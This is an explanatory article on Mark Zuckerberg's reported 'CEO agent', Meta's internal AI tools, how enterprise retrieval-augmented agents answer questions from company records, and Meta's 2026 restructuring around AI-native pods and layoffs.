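# Mark Zuckerberg's CEO agent and Meta's move to AI-native work

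## The March 2026 report and what is known about the agent

On 22 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was building a "CEO agent", an artificial-intelligence system to help him do his job. The reporter, Meghan Bobrowsky, also described several AI tools that Meta's employees had begun to use. She presented the agent and the tools as parts of one effort to make Meta, which then had about 78,000 employees, work more like a start-up.

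Everything publicly known about the CEO agent comes from two sentences in that article. The wider programme is much better documented, so readers can easily forget how little evidence there is for the agent itself.

### Agents, layers and spans

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots), takes several steps towards a goal and can use tools such as search, files and messages. If a manager asks when a product will ship, a chatbot answers from the text it already has. An agent could search the project's files, find no current schedule, message the engineer who keeps the schedule, and report back with a date. The German broadcaster DW made a similar distinction, saying that agents carry out tasks on their own while chatbots simply respond. In practice the difference is less clear, since many chatbots can now search too.

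In management, a layer is one level of managers between the chief executive and the people who do the work. The span of control is the number of people who report to one manager. An individual contributor is an employee who manages nobody.

The more people each manager supervises, the fewer layers of management a company needs. If every manager in a company of 78,000 had eight direct reports, the first five levels below the chief executive would hold 8, 64, 512, 4,096 and 32,768 people, and the company would need a sixth level to fit everyone in. Five layers of managers would then stand between the chief executive and the staff at the bottom. With fifty reports each, the levels could hold 50, 2,500 and 125,000 people, so the company would need only three levels, two of them managers. Meta's real chart is less regular than either example, but the figure of fifty comes from an earlier Journal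 report that a new applied AI engineering group at Meta would put as many as 50 individual contributors under one manager.

"AI-native" describes a company whose teams and routines were built around AI from the start. According to The Decoder's *Meta boss Zuckerberg reportedly builds personal AI agent and plans flatter hierarchies*, Meta wanted to keep pace with AI-native start-ups and match their efficiency. Meta was founded in 2004, so it can rebuild itself to resemble these companies but cannot be AI-native in the strict sense. Zuckerberg used the term more loosely on an earnings call in January 2026, when he spoke of investing in "AI-native tooling", meaning software for Meta's own staff.

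### What the Journal reported, and on whose word

Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO* quotes Bobrowsky's article at length. She reported that Zuckerberg wants everyone inside and outside Meta to eventually have a personal agent, and that he was starting with himself by building one to help him do his job. The agent was unfinished but was "currently helping" him get information faster, for instance by retrieving answers he would otherwise have to get through several levels of staff.

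All of this comes from one "person familiar with the project". PYMNTS's *Meta’s Zuckerberg Creating a CEO Agent to Help With His Job* and the summary of the article in Ben's Bites' *Sources describe Meta's efforts to build and use internal AI tools* also attributed the claim to a single source. Anonymous sourcing is common in business reporting, and there is no particular reason to think the person was wrong. But readers cannot tell whether the source wrote the software, watched Zuckerberg use it or heard about it in a meeting, which makes it hard to judge how much confidence the account deserves. Two days after the article, Zillman (2026), in *What Mark Zuckerberg’s AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example*, called details of the tool scarce and noted that Meta had not immediately returned Fortune's request for comment.

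"Currently helping" describes a working prototype with at least one user. "For instance" leaves room for other uses, though the source named none. The source also did not say how often Zuckerberg consulted the agent or whether he then stopped asking his staff.

Even "is building" could mean either that Zuckerberg was writing the code or that he had told a team to write it. A person who spoke to the Financial Times in April said Zuckerberg spent five to ten hours a week on technical reviews and coding for various AI projects. He may well have written some of the agent himself, though no one has said that he did.

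"Agent" may also be the wrong word for the system. Its one reported use is retrieval, which means finding stored passages relevant to a question so that a language model can answer from them. A chatbot with a good search function over Meta's documents could do that. Perhaps the system also plans its own searches or messages people for missing facts, which would make it an agent, but the only current basis for the label is the source's description.

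The Next Web's *Meta's CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026) correctly described the project's main limit, which is that it speeds up Zuckerberg's access to information but leaves executive decisions with him. The article also called the project a "striking admission" that valuable information gets lost or delayed between Meta's teams and its top executives. Information may well get lost that way at Meta, as at other companies, but the description of the prototype came from one anonymous person, and Meta had not admitted any such problem.

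### The tools that employees use

The evidence for the employees' tools is better, because Bobrowsky had several sources for them and could quote from an internal post.

A Meta employee built Second Brain on Claude, a language model from Meta's AI competitor Anthropic. Among other uses, it can index a project's documents and answer questions about them. Bobrowsky described it as "somewhere between a chatbot and an agent" and reported that it was gaining momentum inside Meta, but did not say how many people used it. The employee told staff in the announcement post that it was "meant to be like an AI chief of staff". A human chief of staff gathers information for an executive, prepares decisions and follows up on overdue work. Second Brain's reported abilities cover only part of the information gathering. The Next Web credited it with organising tasks and surfacing insights, which goes well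 beyond the indexing and querying in the Journal's extracts.

My Claw, a personal agent with access to an employee's chat logs and work files, goes further in that it can contact colleagues or their agents on the employee's behalf. In principle, one employee's agent could ask another's for the status of a project, and the second agent could answer from its owner's files without either employee typing anything. The name recalls OpenClaw, open-source software for building agents that run on a user's own device and connect to messaging apps. The Financial Times reported that Meta was encouraging staff to use OpenClaw's tools and design their own agents, but the similar names do not establish that My Claw runs on OpenClaw.

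Some of Bobrowsky's sources also told her about a group on Meta's internal messaging board where employees' personal agents talk to each other. No one has reported what the agents exchanged there or whether any employee acted on it. The group could have been a way to coordinate work or just a place to experiment.

The tools' popularity is also weak evidence that they are useful. Employees were filling the message board with new uses for AI, but AI use had become a factor in performance reviews. Employees also told Bobrowsky that the company encouraged them to attend tutorials several times a week and to join frequent hackathons.

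Meta also bought agent technology from outside. In December 2025 it paid $2 billion for Manus, a Singapore-based start-up whose agents carry out tasks for users, and it used the tool internally. In April 2026 China ordered the parties to withdraw the deal, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using it. By September Manus was operating independently under its founders again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). Meta also acquired Moltbook, a social-media site for AI agents, in March 2026 and hired its founders. Existing customers could keep using the site "temporarily" (The Decoder, *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*).

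### The animated Zuckerberg

On 13 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Meta was building a photorealistic, three-dimensional AI character of Zuckerberg that could talk with employees in his place. This is a different project from the CEO agent, though many readers have since confused the two. The Irish Times carries the full text as *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff*. Four people told the Financial Times that Meta was working on lifelike AI characters. Three of them said it had recently begun to prioritize the Zuckerberg character, and one said Zuckerberg was personally involved in training and testing it.

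The training material included Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on company strategy. The character could talk with employees and give them feedback, in the hope that they might feel more connected to the founder. The work was at an early stage. Realistic characters need a lot of computing power to avoid lagging in conversation. One person said that influencers and creators might one day have their own characters if the experiment succeeded.

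The Financial Times stated that this effort was separate from the CEO agent. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) explains that the agent assists Zuckerberg, while the character stands in for him. The agent brings him knowledge of the company, and the character would convey his views to employees. An error by the character could therefore reach thousands of employees as the apparent opinion of their boss, whereas an error by the agent misleads only Zuckerberg, who can ask someone else.

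The April article is also the closest thing to a second confirmation that the CEO agent exists, though a weak one. Its reporters described the agent as a real project and distinguished it from the character, but they credited the idea to the Journal and added no detail about how the agent worked, so they may have had no source of their own for it.

### "Co-CEO" and other retellings

Other outlets exaggerated the agent's role as they repeated the story. PC Gamer's *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI co-CEO* put the claim in its title. The headline of TweakTown's *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI agent to help run Meta* also used the term "co-CEO", but the summary below it mentioned only assistance and information retrieval. A co-CEO has the authority to do things like approve a budget or dismiss a vice-president, and nobody has reported that the agent has any such authority.

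ProPakistani's *Mark Zuckerberg is Creating an AI CEO to Replace Him* (2026) made the strongest claim in its title, but its text correctly described a tool to assist him with his daily responsibilities. The Independent's *Mark Zuckerberg builds AI CEO to help him run Meta* (2026) said the agent could perform some of his duties "autonomously". Nothing in the Journal's description supports that word, since the agent it describes looks up information and Zuckerberg does the rest.

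AI Productivity's *Zuckerberg Is Building a Personal AI Agent to Replace Layers of Management* makes a subtler mistake in reporting that the agent runs on Claude. Bobrowsky wrote that about Second Brain. The error matters more than a loose headline because it would mean that Zuckerberg was putting his questions about Meta to a competitor's model, which is relevant to anyone assessing the system's security. The title is also misleading, because an agent that lets a chief executive bypass his managers when he has a question does not remove them. Removing managers is a separate decision, which Meta took up in its wider reorganisation.

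### After March

Neither Meta nor Zuckerberg appears to have spoken publicly about the CEO agent between the Journal's report and early December 2026, even when Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, on 8 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described Muse as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. Zuckerberg discussed his own use of Muse in a long interview for the launch with the journalist Alex Heath. The examples in Heath's summary, Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, are from his personal life: organising baking projects with his daughter and getting criticism of his martial-arts training. None involves running Meta, and the summary does not mention the CEO agent.

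No one at Meta has publicly connected Muse with the CEO agent. Muse may be a public version of the agent, or the earlier project may have become part of Muse. But Muse works with a person's own email, messages and social-media accounts, whereas the CEO agent was reportedly meant to reach knowledge that other people in a company hold.

In April, Meta put Emily Dalton Smith in charge of transforming its internal tools. She left about two months later, according to Clubic's *Des nouvelles de chez Meta* (2026). In August, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) used internal documents to trace how Project OT, the wider plan to overhaul Meta's workforce around AI, had unravelled. These events don't show whether Zuckerberg, the agent's only known user, kept using it.

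### What Meta has not disclosed

For a system that has drawn so much comment, the gaps are basic ones.

- The model. Meta develops language models of its own, and Second Brain shows that its staff could also build on Claude. Either could power the agent.
- The data it can reach. My Claw reads its owner's chat logs and work files. An agent that spares the chief executive a trip through several layers of staff presumably reads a good deal more than his own files, but whether that includes employees' private messages, personnel records or unpublished accounts is unknown.
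- Its accuracy. Meta has published no test and no error rate, and there is not even an anecdote about a question that the agent got right or wrong. Nor has anyone described how Zuckerberg checks an answer before he relies on it.
- Its power to act. The source described retrieval only. Whether the agent can also send messages or assign work in his name is an open question, and a serious one, since an employee who receives a request from the chief executive's agent may feel bound to treat it as an order.
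- Who else sees the traffic. A log of the chief executive's questions would show what worries him, and staff who could read it would have reason to prepare their documents accordingly.
- Whether it is still in use.

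## How an agent finds answers in a company's files and messages

Meta has not published the design of Zuckerberg's agent, but most of the tools that other companies and researchers have described for answering questions from internal documents use retrieval-augmented generation. The software retrieves passages from the company's records and gives them to a language model to answer from, because the model's training data does not include information such as last week's project update.

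A company could instead train a model on its files, but it would be hard to keep those files secret from people who used the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that only people allowed to read every sensitive document in the training set should have access to such a model. With retrieval, the software can choose which documents the model sees each time someone asks a question.

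The Journal's description of Second Brain, quoted by Slashdot, mentions only indexing and querying. It does not cover how the tool splits documents, ranks passages or checks permissions, so the explanation of those steps below is based on general practice.

Suppose a chief executive asks such a tool whether Heron, an invented product, will ship in June. The official plan gives June as the date. But an engineer has written in the team's chat channel that the battery supplier missed its deadline again and that June is impossible.

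### Collecting, splitting and indexing

A company keeps its records in many systems, such as file stores, chat services and customer databases, and the tool needs a connection to each. If it could read Heron's files but not the team's chats, it would find the plan and answer that Heron will ship in June.

Many tools prepare the text before anyone asks a question. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (Saragadam, Sharma and Pujari, 2026) describes DocuSearch, a tool for network engineers at the Indian telecoms company Vodafone Idea. DocuSearch monitors a folder for new files, extracts their text and cuts it into passages of 900 characters, roughly 150 words. Neighbouring passages overlap by 140 characters, so a short sentence on the boundary stays whole in at least one of them. The developers tried several lengths and found that shorter passages often held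 too little to answer a question, while longer ones made the search less precise.

Search results also depend on where documents are cut into passages. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) found that grouping whole paragraphs put a relevant passage at the top of the results for about 24% of queries, compared with 2–3% for simple cuts at a fixed number of characters. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) reported a more favorable result for fixed-size cuts. When the search covered a whole collection, both fixed-size and paragraph cuts worked better than cuts chosen by a language model. The model's cuts worked better for finding a passage inside one document.

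Chat messages are hard to index because they often leave out context. The engineer who wrote about the battery supplier had no reason to mention Heron, since everyone in the channel was working on it. One remedy is to attach a short description to each text before indexing it. Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, tried this on financial reports, adding details such as the company and the reporting period. The share of questions for which the right document appeared among the top five results rose from 69.5% to 71.7%. The gain might be larger for chats, where a message can be meaningless without the name of its channel, but Akarsu and colleagues did not test chats.

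### Matching words and meanings

The software usually searches in two ways. One is keyword search, which looks for passages containing the words in the question. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage higher for matching rare words than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less to the score. It also adjusts for length, since a long passage will contain more of the words by chance.

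To search by meaning, the software uses a separate model to turn each passage and the question into an embedding, a long list of numbers (1,024 in DocuSearch). Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software then looks for the passages whose embeddings point in the direction closest to the question's. A question about a "delayed release" can therefore turn up a message about a "launch that slipped", even though the two phrases share no words.

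Embeddings are worse than keyword search at matching exact names and figures, which company documents are full of. On 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents, Akarsu and colleagues found that keyword search put the right document in the top five for 64.4% of questions and embeddings for 58.7%. Combining the two raised this to 69.5%.

To combine the two lists, the software can give each passage 1/(60 + its rank) points from each list and add the points up. A passage that comes fifth in both lists scores 1/65 + 1/65 = 0.031. A passage that comes first in one list and thirtieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.028, so it ranks lower. The formula favors passages that both methods rank fairly high. Research agents still use it. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes agents that applied it, with the same constant of 60, to an index of about 922 million passages.

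A slower model can then read each of the best candidates alongside the question and put the candidates in a better order. This step raised the figure in Akarsu and colleagues' test from 69.5% to 81.6%, more than any other change they tried. DocuSearch also drops near-duplicates at this stage. Otherwise, ten copies of the Heron plan in ten slide decks could crowd out the one message that contradicts it.

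### Checking permissions

Some matching passages may come from documents that the person asking isn't allowed to read. The software can exclude these documents before it searches, or filter the results or the finished answer. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting these systems, concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. In one experiment it covers, a check inside the database cut leaks between customers' data from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

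Such a check needs accurate labels on every document, and companies often lack them. A language model could instead judge who may see each document, but it will sometimes be wrong. The system in *ARBITER* (2025) applied access rules with 85% accuracy on test data, which its developers did not yet consider good enough to deploy.

### Writing an answer with sources

The model now receives the question, the remaining passages and some instructions. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) gives a typical set of instructions: the model should answer only from data it has read, keep reading long results until it has seen every matching record, allow for the same person or company appearing in several systems, and decline to answer when the data are insufficient.

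Models do not always follow such instructions, so DocuSearch queries the model a second time to check whether the passage supports the answer. If it does not, the software tries another passage. In tests, unsupported answers fell from 21.4% with an ordinary single pass to 6.8% with the full system. When Saragadam and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time, removing this check worsened the results most. Answers took 12.6 seconds on average, with two thirds of that time spent evaluating passages and answers.

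An answer can be false even when a company document fully supports it. "Heron will ship in June" would pass DocuSearch's check because the plan supports it. With a citation, the chief executive can open the plan, see that nobody has edited it since February, and ask again.

### Searching again

A single search often fails because the question doesn't contain the words needed to find the answer. The chief executive asked about June, and he may never have heard of the battery supplier. An agent can learn about the supplier from one document and then search for it.

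*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which the model can run up to five differently worded searches at once and get up to ten results for each. The model can also look for particular words inside a document, or open the document and read up to 1,800 lines at a time. After each step it either uses another tool or writes an answer with citations. When the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the software makes the model summarise its findings and choose which sources to keep, then deletes the rest. After 15 rounds the model has to answer with what it has.

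For Heron, the agent might first search for the ship date and find the plan. It would open the plan and see that the schedule depends on a battery delivery in April. It would then search for the supplier's name and find the engineer's message. The agent could reply that the plan lists a June ship date but the team no longer believes it, with a link to each source.

In Microsoft's tests on a benchmark of difficult questions, the top result captured 8.4% of the relevant documents after a single search and 49.6% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could keep searching with the same search engine. The agent processed about 2.6 times as much text. It did worst on questions with many relevant documents, because it tended to read a few promising ones closely instead of covering them all. "Which of our projects are running late?" is that kind of question, and a chief executive probably asks it more often than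 he asks about one battery supplier.

The Journal's report leaves open whether Second Brain searches repeatedly in this way.

### Databases, other agents and actions

Many of the answers a chief executive wants are not written in any document. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of how many open orders a customer has. To answer this, an agent has to match the customer's name to the right record, find the tables that hold the orders, and then write and run a database query. If the query links two tables by the wrong column, it can return a wrong number that looks plausible.

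Ahmed compared two designs on 21 questions about synthetic data. An agent that turned each question straight into a query broke the access rules seven times. A second agent, which checked permissions, names and table links before running anything, never broke them. The two were equally accurate on the questions they were right to answer, so the checks made the agent safer but no better at writing queries.

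An agent that can send messages, as My Claw can, does not have to rely on stored records. If the chief executive's agent messaged the Heron engineer directly, it could get information that nobody had written down. If it messaged the engineer's agent instead, it could lose or distort part of the reply when summarising it, much as a manager can.

Meta (2025) described a more formal exchange between agents for access to its data warehouse. An employee's agent infers from recent activity why the employee needs certain data and sends a request to an agent that acts for the data's owner. The owner's agent examines the query and the owner's written procedures, then returns a decision with its reasons. The system uses fixed rules to check the decision for risk, and a daily budget limits how much data each employee can see this way. At the time, humans still oversaw permission requests, though Meta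 expected the agents to become more autonomous.

An agent with permission to write as well as read could also change Heron's schedule or assign someone to chase the supplier. A mistake would then alter the company's records before anyone had read the answer. Read-only access avoids this, but people can still act on bad advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an engineer did so and exposed user data to unauthorised colleagues.

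### Why a chief executive's agent is harder to restrict

The permission check removes a large part of the company's records from every search by most employees, but it may remove almost nothing when a chief executive searches. Meta's data budgets would not limit the search much either, because Meta bases each budget on how much data a person typically uses, and a chief executive who asked about the whole company every day would have a very large one.

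Wide access becomes a problem when the agent's answers reach people other than the chief executive. Suppose the agent also finds a confidential plan to close the Heron team in the autumn. If he asks it to draft a reply to Heron's product manager, a phrase like "in the team's remaining months" would reveal the plan. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the software check every recipient's permissions before the model sees any source for the text. The software can ask for consent to use a restricted source if a person reviews the draft, but it should leave that source out if the agent sends messages by itself.

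This seems right for emails, where the software can identify the recipients. It cannot help when the chief executive reads an answer and repeats it in a meeting. A company could avoid this risk by limiting every answer to documents that all employees may read, but then the agent would give him little beyond what he could find on the company intranet.

An agent may also reveal sensitive information using only unrestricted files. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can infer secrets by combining harmless fragments from several documents. An agent that reads everything has the most fragments to combine. For example, it could infer an acquisition from travel bookings, a lawyer's calendar and a request for office space.

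The agent's questions can leak information too. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that search private company files and the public web for the same task. An agent's web queries may expose what it has just read in the files. Messages inside the company carry a similar risk. If the chief executive's agent asked the engineer's agent how many of the Heron staff could move to other projects by October, the engineer might guess why.

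### Where errors enter

Some knowledge is not recorded anywhere. When Meta (2026) used AI agents to document its data pipelines, the agents found more than 50 working rules that nobody had written down, and breaking some of them made software fail without warning. In a separate article on a compliance tool, Meta (2026) wrote that the most valuable specialist knowledge is in people's heads. Meta calls part of that tool an "organizational second brain", but it is a different system from the Second Brain in the Journal's report. It relies on more than 200 curated files that state how the organisation interprets its rules, and uses ordinary search for the rest. When the evidence supports more than one reading, the agent hands the question to an expert. Maintaining such files is practical for one specialist field, but it would be a huge job for everything a chief executive might ask about.

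Old records mislead agents because they look just like current ones. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the simulated systems of an invented company with two roadmaps, one in use and one that people had stopped updating. Twelve agents tried to find which engineer had the most open work on the roadmap, and all 36 of their attempts failed.

Records can also conflict. In the same company, the sales system listed "Timing revisit next year" as the reason for a lost sale, but on a recorded call the customer blamed an outage. Another customer received several renewal offers and signed one, which the agents identified correctly in only 1 of 36 attempts. The strongest models made fewer searches on the roadmap and renewal questions than on any others, and they never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents probably found a plausible value and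 stopped searching.

The wording of a question can also cause errors. "Why did marketing delay Heron?" will draw the search towards documents about marketing, even if something else caused the delay. The closest evidence comes from a technique in which a model guesses an answer and the software searches for passages that resemble the guess. With this technique, embedding search put the right document in the top five for 54.4% of financial questions, down from 58.7% without it, because the guesses contained wrong figures. A chief executive's mistaken theory could mislead a search in the same way, though the experiment did not test leading questions.

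Finally, the model can find the right passage and summarise it badly. "We will miss June unless the supplier recovers" might become "on track for June, with some supplier risk". In a long search, this can happen before the model writes its answer, when it condenses its notes and the software deletes the passages it did not select.

### Managers and agent compared on one warning

These errors add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer's warning has to pass through four layers of managers to reach the chief executive, and each layer passes it on with probability 0.9. The warning reaches the chief executive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

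The agent skips the managers, but it can only find what people have written. Suppose staff write down 70% of warnings, the agent finds 80% of those, and it faithfully reports 90% of the ones it finds. Then about 50% of warnings reach the CEO (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50), fewer than would get there through the managers.

The result is easy to reverse, as the table shows. Each row changes only the assumption named in it.

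| Assumption | Through managers | Through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Seven layers instead of four | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Each layer passes the warning on with probability 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Staff write down 95% of warnings | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Agent finds and reports with probability 0.98 each | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Two layers instead of four | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Staff write down 50% of warnings | 0.66 | 0.36 |

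Even if the agent found every written warning, it would deliver only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of all warnings, so better search alone would not be enough. The share of warnings that staff write down matters more, and the agent could change that share. If engineers knew that Zuckerberg's agent read their chats, they might write more openly in the hope that he would notice, or they might discuss awkward subjects only by phone.

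An agent that could message people would recover some of the unwritten warnings. If engineers told it about half of them when it asked, and it reported those with the same 0.9 reliability, its total would rise to 0.64, almost level with the managers. If it had to go through a chain of four other agents, each of which kept a warning with probability 0.9, warnings would be lost at each step, as they are in the management chain.

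The calculation also favors the agent by assuming that someone asks the right question. A manager can raise a problem the chief executive has never thought about, whereas Zuckerberg's agent is reportedly used to retrieve answers. If he thought to ask about only half the problems, the agent's figure would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. An agent that looked for warnings every morning without being asked would avoid this, but it would also have to decide which warnings deserved his attention.

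A chief executive can use both the managers and the agent. If the two missed warnings independently, at least one of them would deliver a given warning with probability 1 − (0.34 × 0.50) = 0.83. The real gain would be smaller if managers often hold back the same warnings that nobody wants to put in writing.

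## Meta's reorganisation around agents in 2026

Zuckerberg's agent let him get answers without going through his managers. During the same months, he and his executives were planning to employ fewer managers and to give agents much of the work done by the people below them.

Most public knowledge of that plan comes from Katie Paul's August 2026 investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. She used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and interviewed more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's summary, *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Meta then confirmed the outline of the plan.

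### Start-ups in Asia and a retreat in Hawaii

Meta had thinned out its management before. In 2023, Zuckerberg's "year of efficiency", the company asked many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave. Staff called this "flattening", according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026).

In 2025 some Meta executives, including Alex Schultz, the chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product, visited Asia. Three people familiar with the trips told Reuters that the executives admired how start-ups there had built their organisational charts around AI. Meta also commissioned research into how AI start-ups were organised, and ran pilot projects to work out what being "AI native" would mean for the company. In *The Pulse*, a column in his newsletter for software engineers, Gergely Orosz quotes Reuters on these studies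 and cautions that the start-ups are small because they have grown slowly, without mass layoffs, whereas Meta would have to shrink existing teams.

Gleit gave Reuters a slightly different account of the origins in June 2026. She had spent a lot of time in Meta's own Singapore office, and said that some of its American teams had borrowed from the way people worked there. By her account, employees rather than executives came up with many of the ideas. That may be true of the small-team experiments, but the company-wide plan came from Meta's leadership.

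In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, during their annual leadership retreat at his compound in Hawaii. Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups would oversee the virtual workers. The News International's *Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (2026) describes the goal as AI-ready tools running workflows with minimal human oversight.

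In planning for such a company, executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, two people familiar with the project told Reuters. Some of the affected employees would move to new units and others would lose their jobs. A human-resources executive projected in an internal document that the layoffs would match or exceed Meta's cuts of around 25% three years earlier. On a workforce of about 78,000, 25% would be roughly 19,500 people. Under the plan, Meta would make the changes in two waves, in May and November, and would also close open positions and push out people it rated as poor performers.

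Zuckerberg gave investors a milder account on an earnings call on 28 January, saying that 2026 would be the year when "AI starts to dramatically change the way that we work". Meta was flattening teams and giving employees better AI tools, and some projects that once needed big teams now needed only "a single, very talented person", according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Listeners could have inferred that Meta might want fewer people, but Zuckerberg presented the tools as a way for each employee to do more. The size of the cuts under discussion stayed private until Reuters began reporting on them in March.

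### Pods at Reality Labs

The first large trial took place in Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. Around 1,000 people in its developer-tools department moved into "AI-native pods", small teams that mix professions and work towards one specific result. An engineer in a pod might take on design work. Business Insider obtained the memo announcing the pilot, and The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* summarises it. The stated goal was a major increase in productivity and product quality.

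The department abolished its old job titles and made everyone an "AI Builder", an "AI Pod Lead" or an "AI Org Lead". Daily AI News called this the most aggressive AI-based reorganisation known at Meta at the time. The new titles suggest that a hierarchy remained, with pod leads running individual pods and org leads running groups of them, though pod leads may not have had a manager's usual powers over pay and promotion.

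A department that makes tools for other Meta staff was a cautious place to start. If a pod released something broken, it would affect colleagues first, and they could complain directly. But success there would not have proved that pods could run Instagram, where a mistake can reach billions of people.

### One manager for 50 people

In early March Meta set up its applied AI engineering group, later known as Applied AI, with up to 50 individual contributors to each manager. Maher Saba, a vice-president at Reality Labs, would lead the group and report to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. LeadDev's *Meta’s new AI unit takes flat management structures to the extreme* (2026), which relies on an internal memo seen by the Wall Street Journal, describes the group's purpose as building "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". The group would work with Meta Superintelligence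 Labs, which develops the company's language models.

By June the group had about 6,500 members. It would need 130 front-line managers at 50 people per manager, and more than 800 at eight per manager. A manager who talked with each of 50 people for half an hour a week would spend 25 hours a week on those conversations, so the 50-to-one ratio only works if people need little individual attention or get it from someone else.

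Applied AI and the Reality Labs pods both involved fewer managers, but they changed different things. The pods changed who worked together, by putting an engineer, a designer and a product manager in one very small team. Applied AI's 50-to-one rule changed only reporting lines. A company could adopt either without the other, and Meta later combined them.

### Coding targets and performance reviews

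Meta also wanted employees in its existing teams to use AI far more. According to leaked documents described by Particle News, the target for the first half of 2026 was for 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI. Committed code is code an engineer has added to the company's shared codebase.

The engineers could have met the target with AI contributing to only about 49% of their code (0.65 × 0.75). This assumes that they all committed the same amount, and that 65% of them wrote just over three quarters of their code with AI while the rest used none. The target also didn't measure the quality of the software, so an engineer could raise her percentage by asking an agent for code that nobody needed.

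She had a reason to want a high percentage, because Meta's guidance tied performance reviews to "AI-driven impact". Employees also had a tool called the AI Performance Assistant for the review process. A fair reviewer could give more credit for one valuable agent than for many pointless prompts, but an employee who avoided AI altogether would have had no AI-driven impact to report.

Along with the targets, Meta held an "AI Transformation Week" in which employees learned to use agents for coding, summaries and reports. Bosworth led the wider campaign, which Meta called AI for Work.

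### The AI-Native Playbook

An internal post titled "AI-Native Playbook" set out the structure Meta wanted its product teams to adopt. Pods of three to five people working with AI agents would replace Meta's conventional teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". The pods would report to a unit head responsible for 30 to 50 people, and Meta would remove the layers of middle management in between.

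For example, a unit of 40 people with eight to a manager would need five team managers under its head. In the playbook's structure, the head would be responsible for all 40, in 8 to 13 pods. The five team managers would have to become builders, move elsewhere or leave.

The unit heads would have help from human-resources staff and "AI systems", and "agent-assisted analysis" would set each day's priorities. Meta declined to explain what the AI systems were, but said that decisions on performance ratings and promotions "were and are made by people, not AI". This does not rule out software gathering evidence or drafting assessments for the person who decides, and someone with 50 assessments to complete would be tempted to rely on those drafts.

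The playbook left open how many people would lose their jobs. Meta could have divided a team of 15 into four pods and kept everyone, or given all the team's work to one pod of four, leaving 11 people (73%) without a place on the team. Orosz concludes that Meta's leaders expected pods of three to five to do the work of 10 to 20 people. He cites an internal presentation, obtained by Reuters, that compared "traditional" with "AI-native" teams. The 60% scenarios fit his interpretation, since they make little sense if Meta meant only to divide its staff into smaller groups.

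Orosz also names some practical difficulties with teams this small. One is on-call duty, in which engineers take turns to respond when software breaks. He reckons a healthy rota needs at least six engineers, more than a whole pod, so pods would have to share the duty with others who knew their software less well. Another is absences. If one person is on holiday, another is ill and a third has an appointment, a team of 15 would barely notice, but a pod of five would be down to two people.

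By June at least 11 units had adopted pods. They included engineering and research teams, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, another summary of the Reuters investigation. Neither summary gives the size of the units, so a few hundred or several thousand employees could have been working in pods.

### The night of 19 May

In March Reuters reported that Meta was planning layoffs that might affect 20% or more of its workforce. Meta dismissed the report as "speculative". According to TechSpot, most employees had not yet heard about the wider restructuring, and company leaders largely avoided discussing it with them. Senior managers were told to say that jobs would "evolve" because of AI. In April Reuters reported that Meta would make a first cut of 10% on 20 May, with more to follow later in the year.

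On 29 April Meta (2026) announced first-quarter revenue of $56.3 billion, 33% more than a year earlier, and operating income of $22.9 billion. Its main financial pressure was its spending on AI, and it wanted to offset part of that cost with a smaller workforce.

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off the planning for November, but the first wave of layoffs went ahead the next day. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, and dropped plans to fill 6,000 open positions. Tronco reports that a disproportionate number of those laid off were managers. In the same week, Meta moved some 7,000 people into AI roles.

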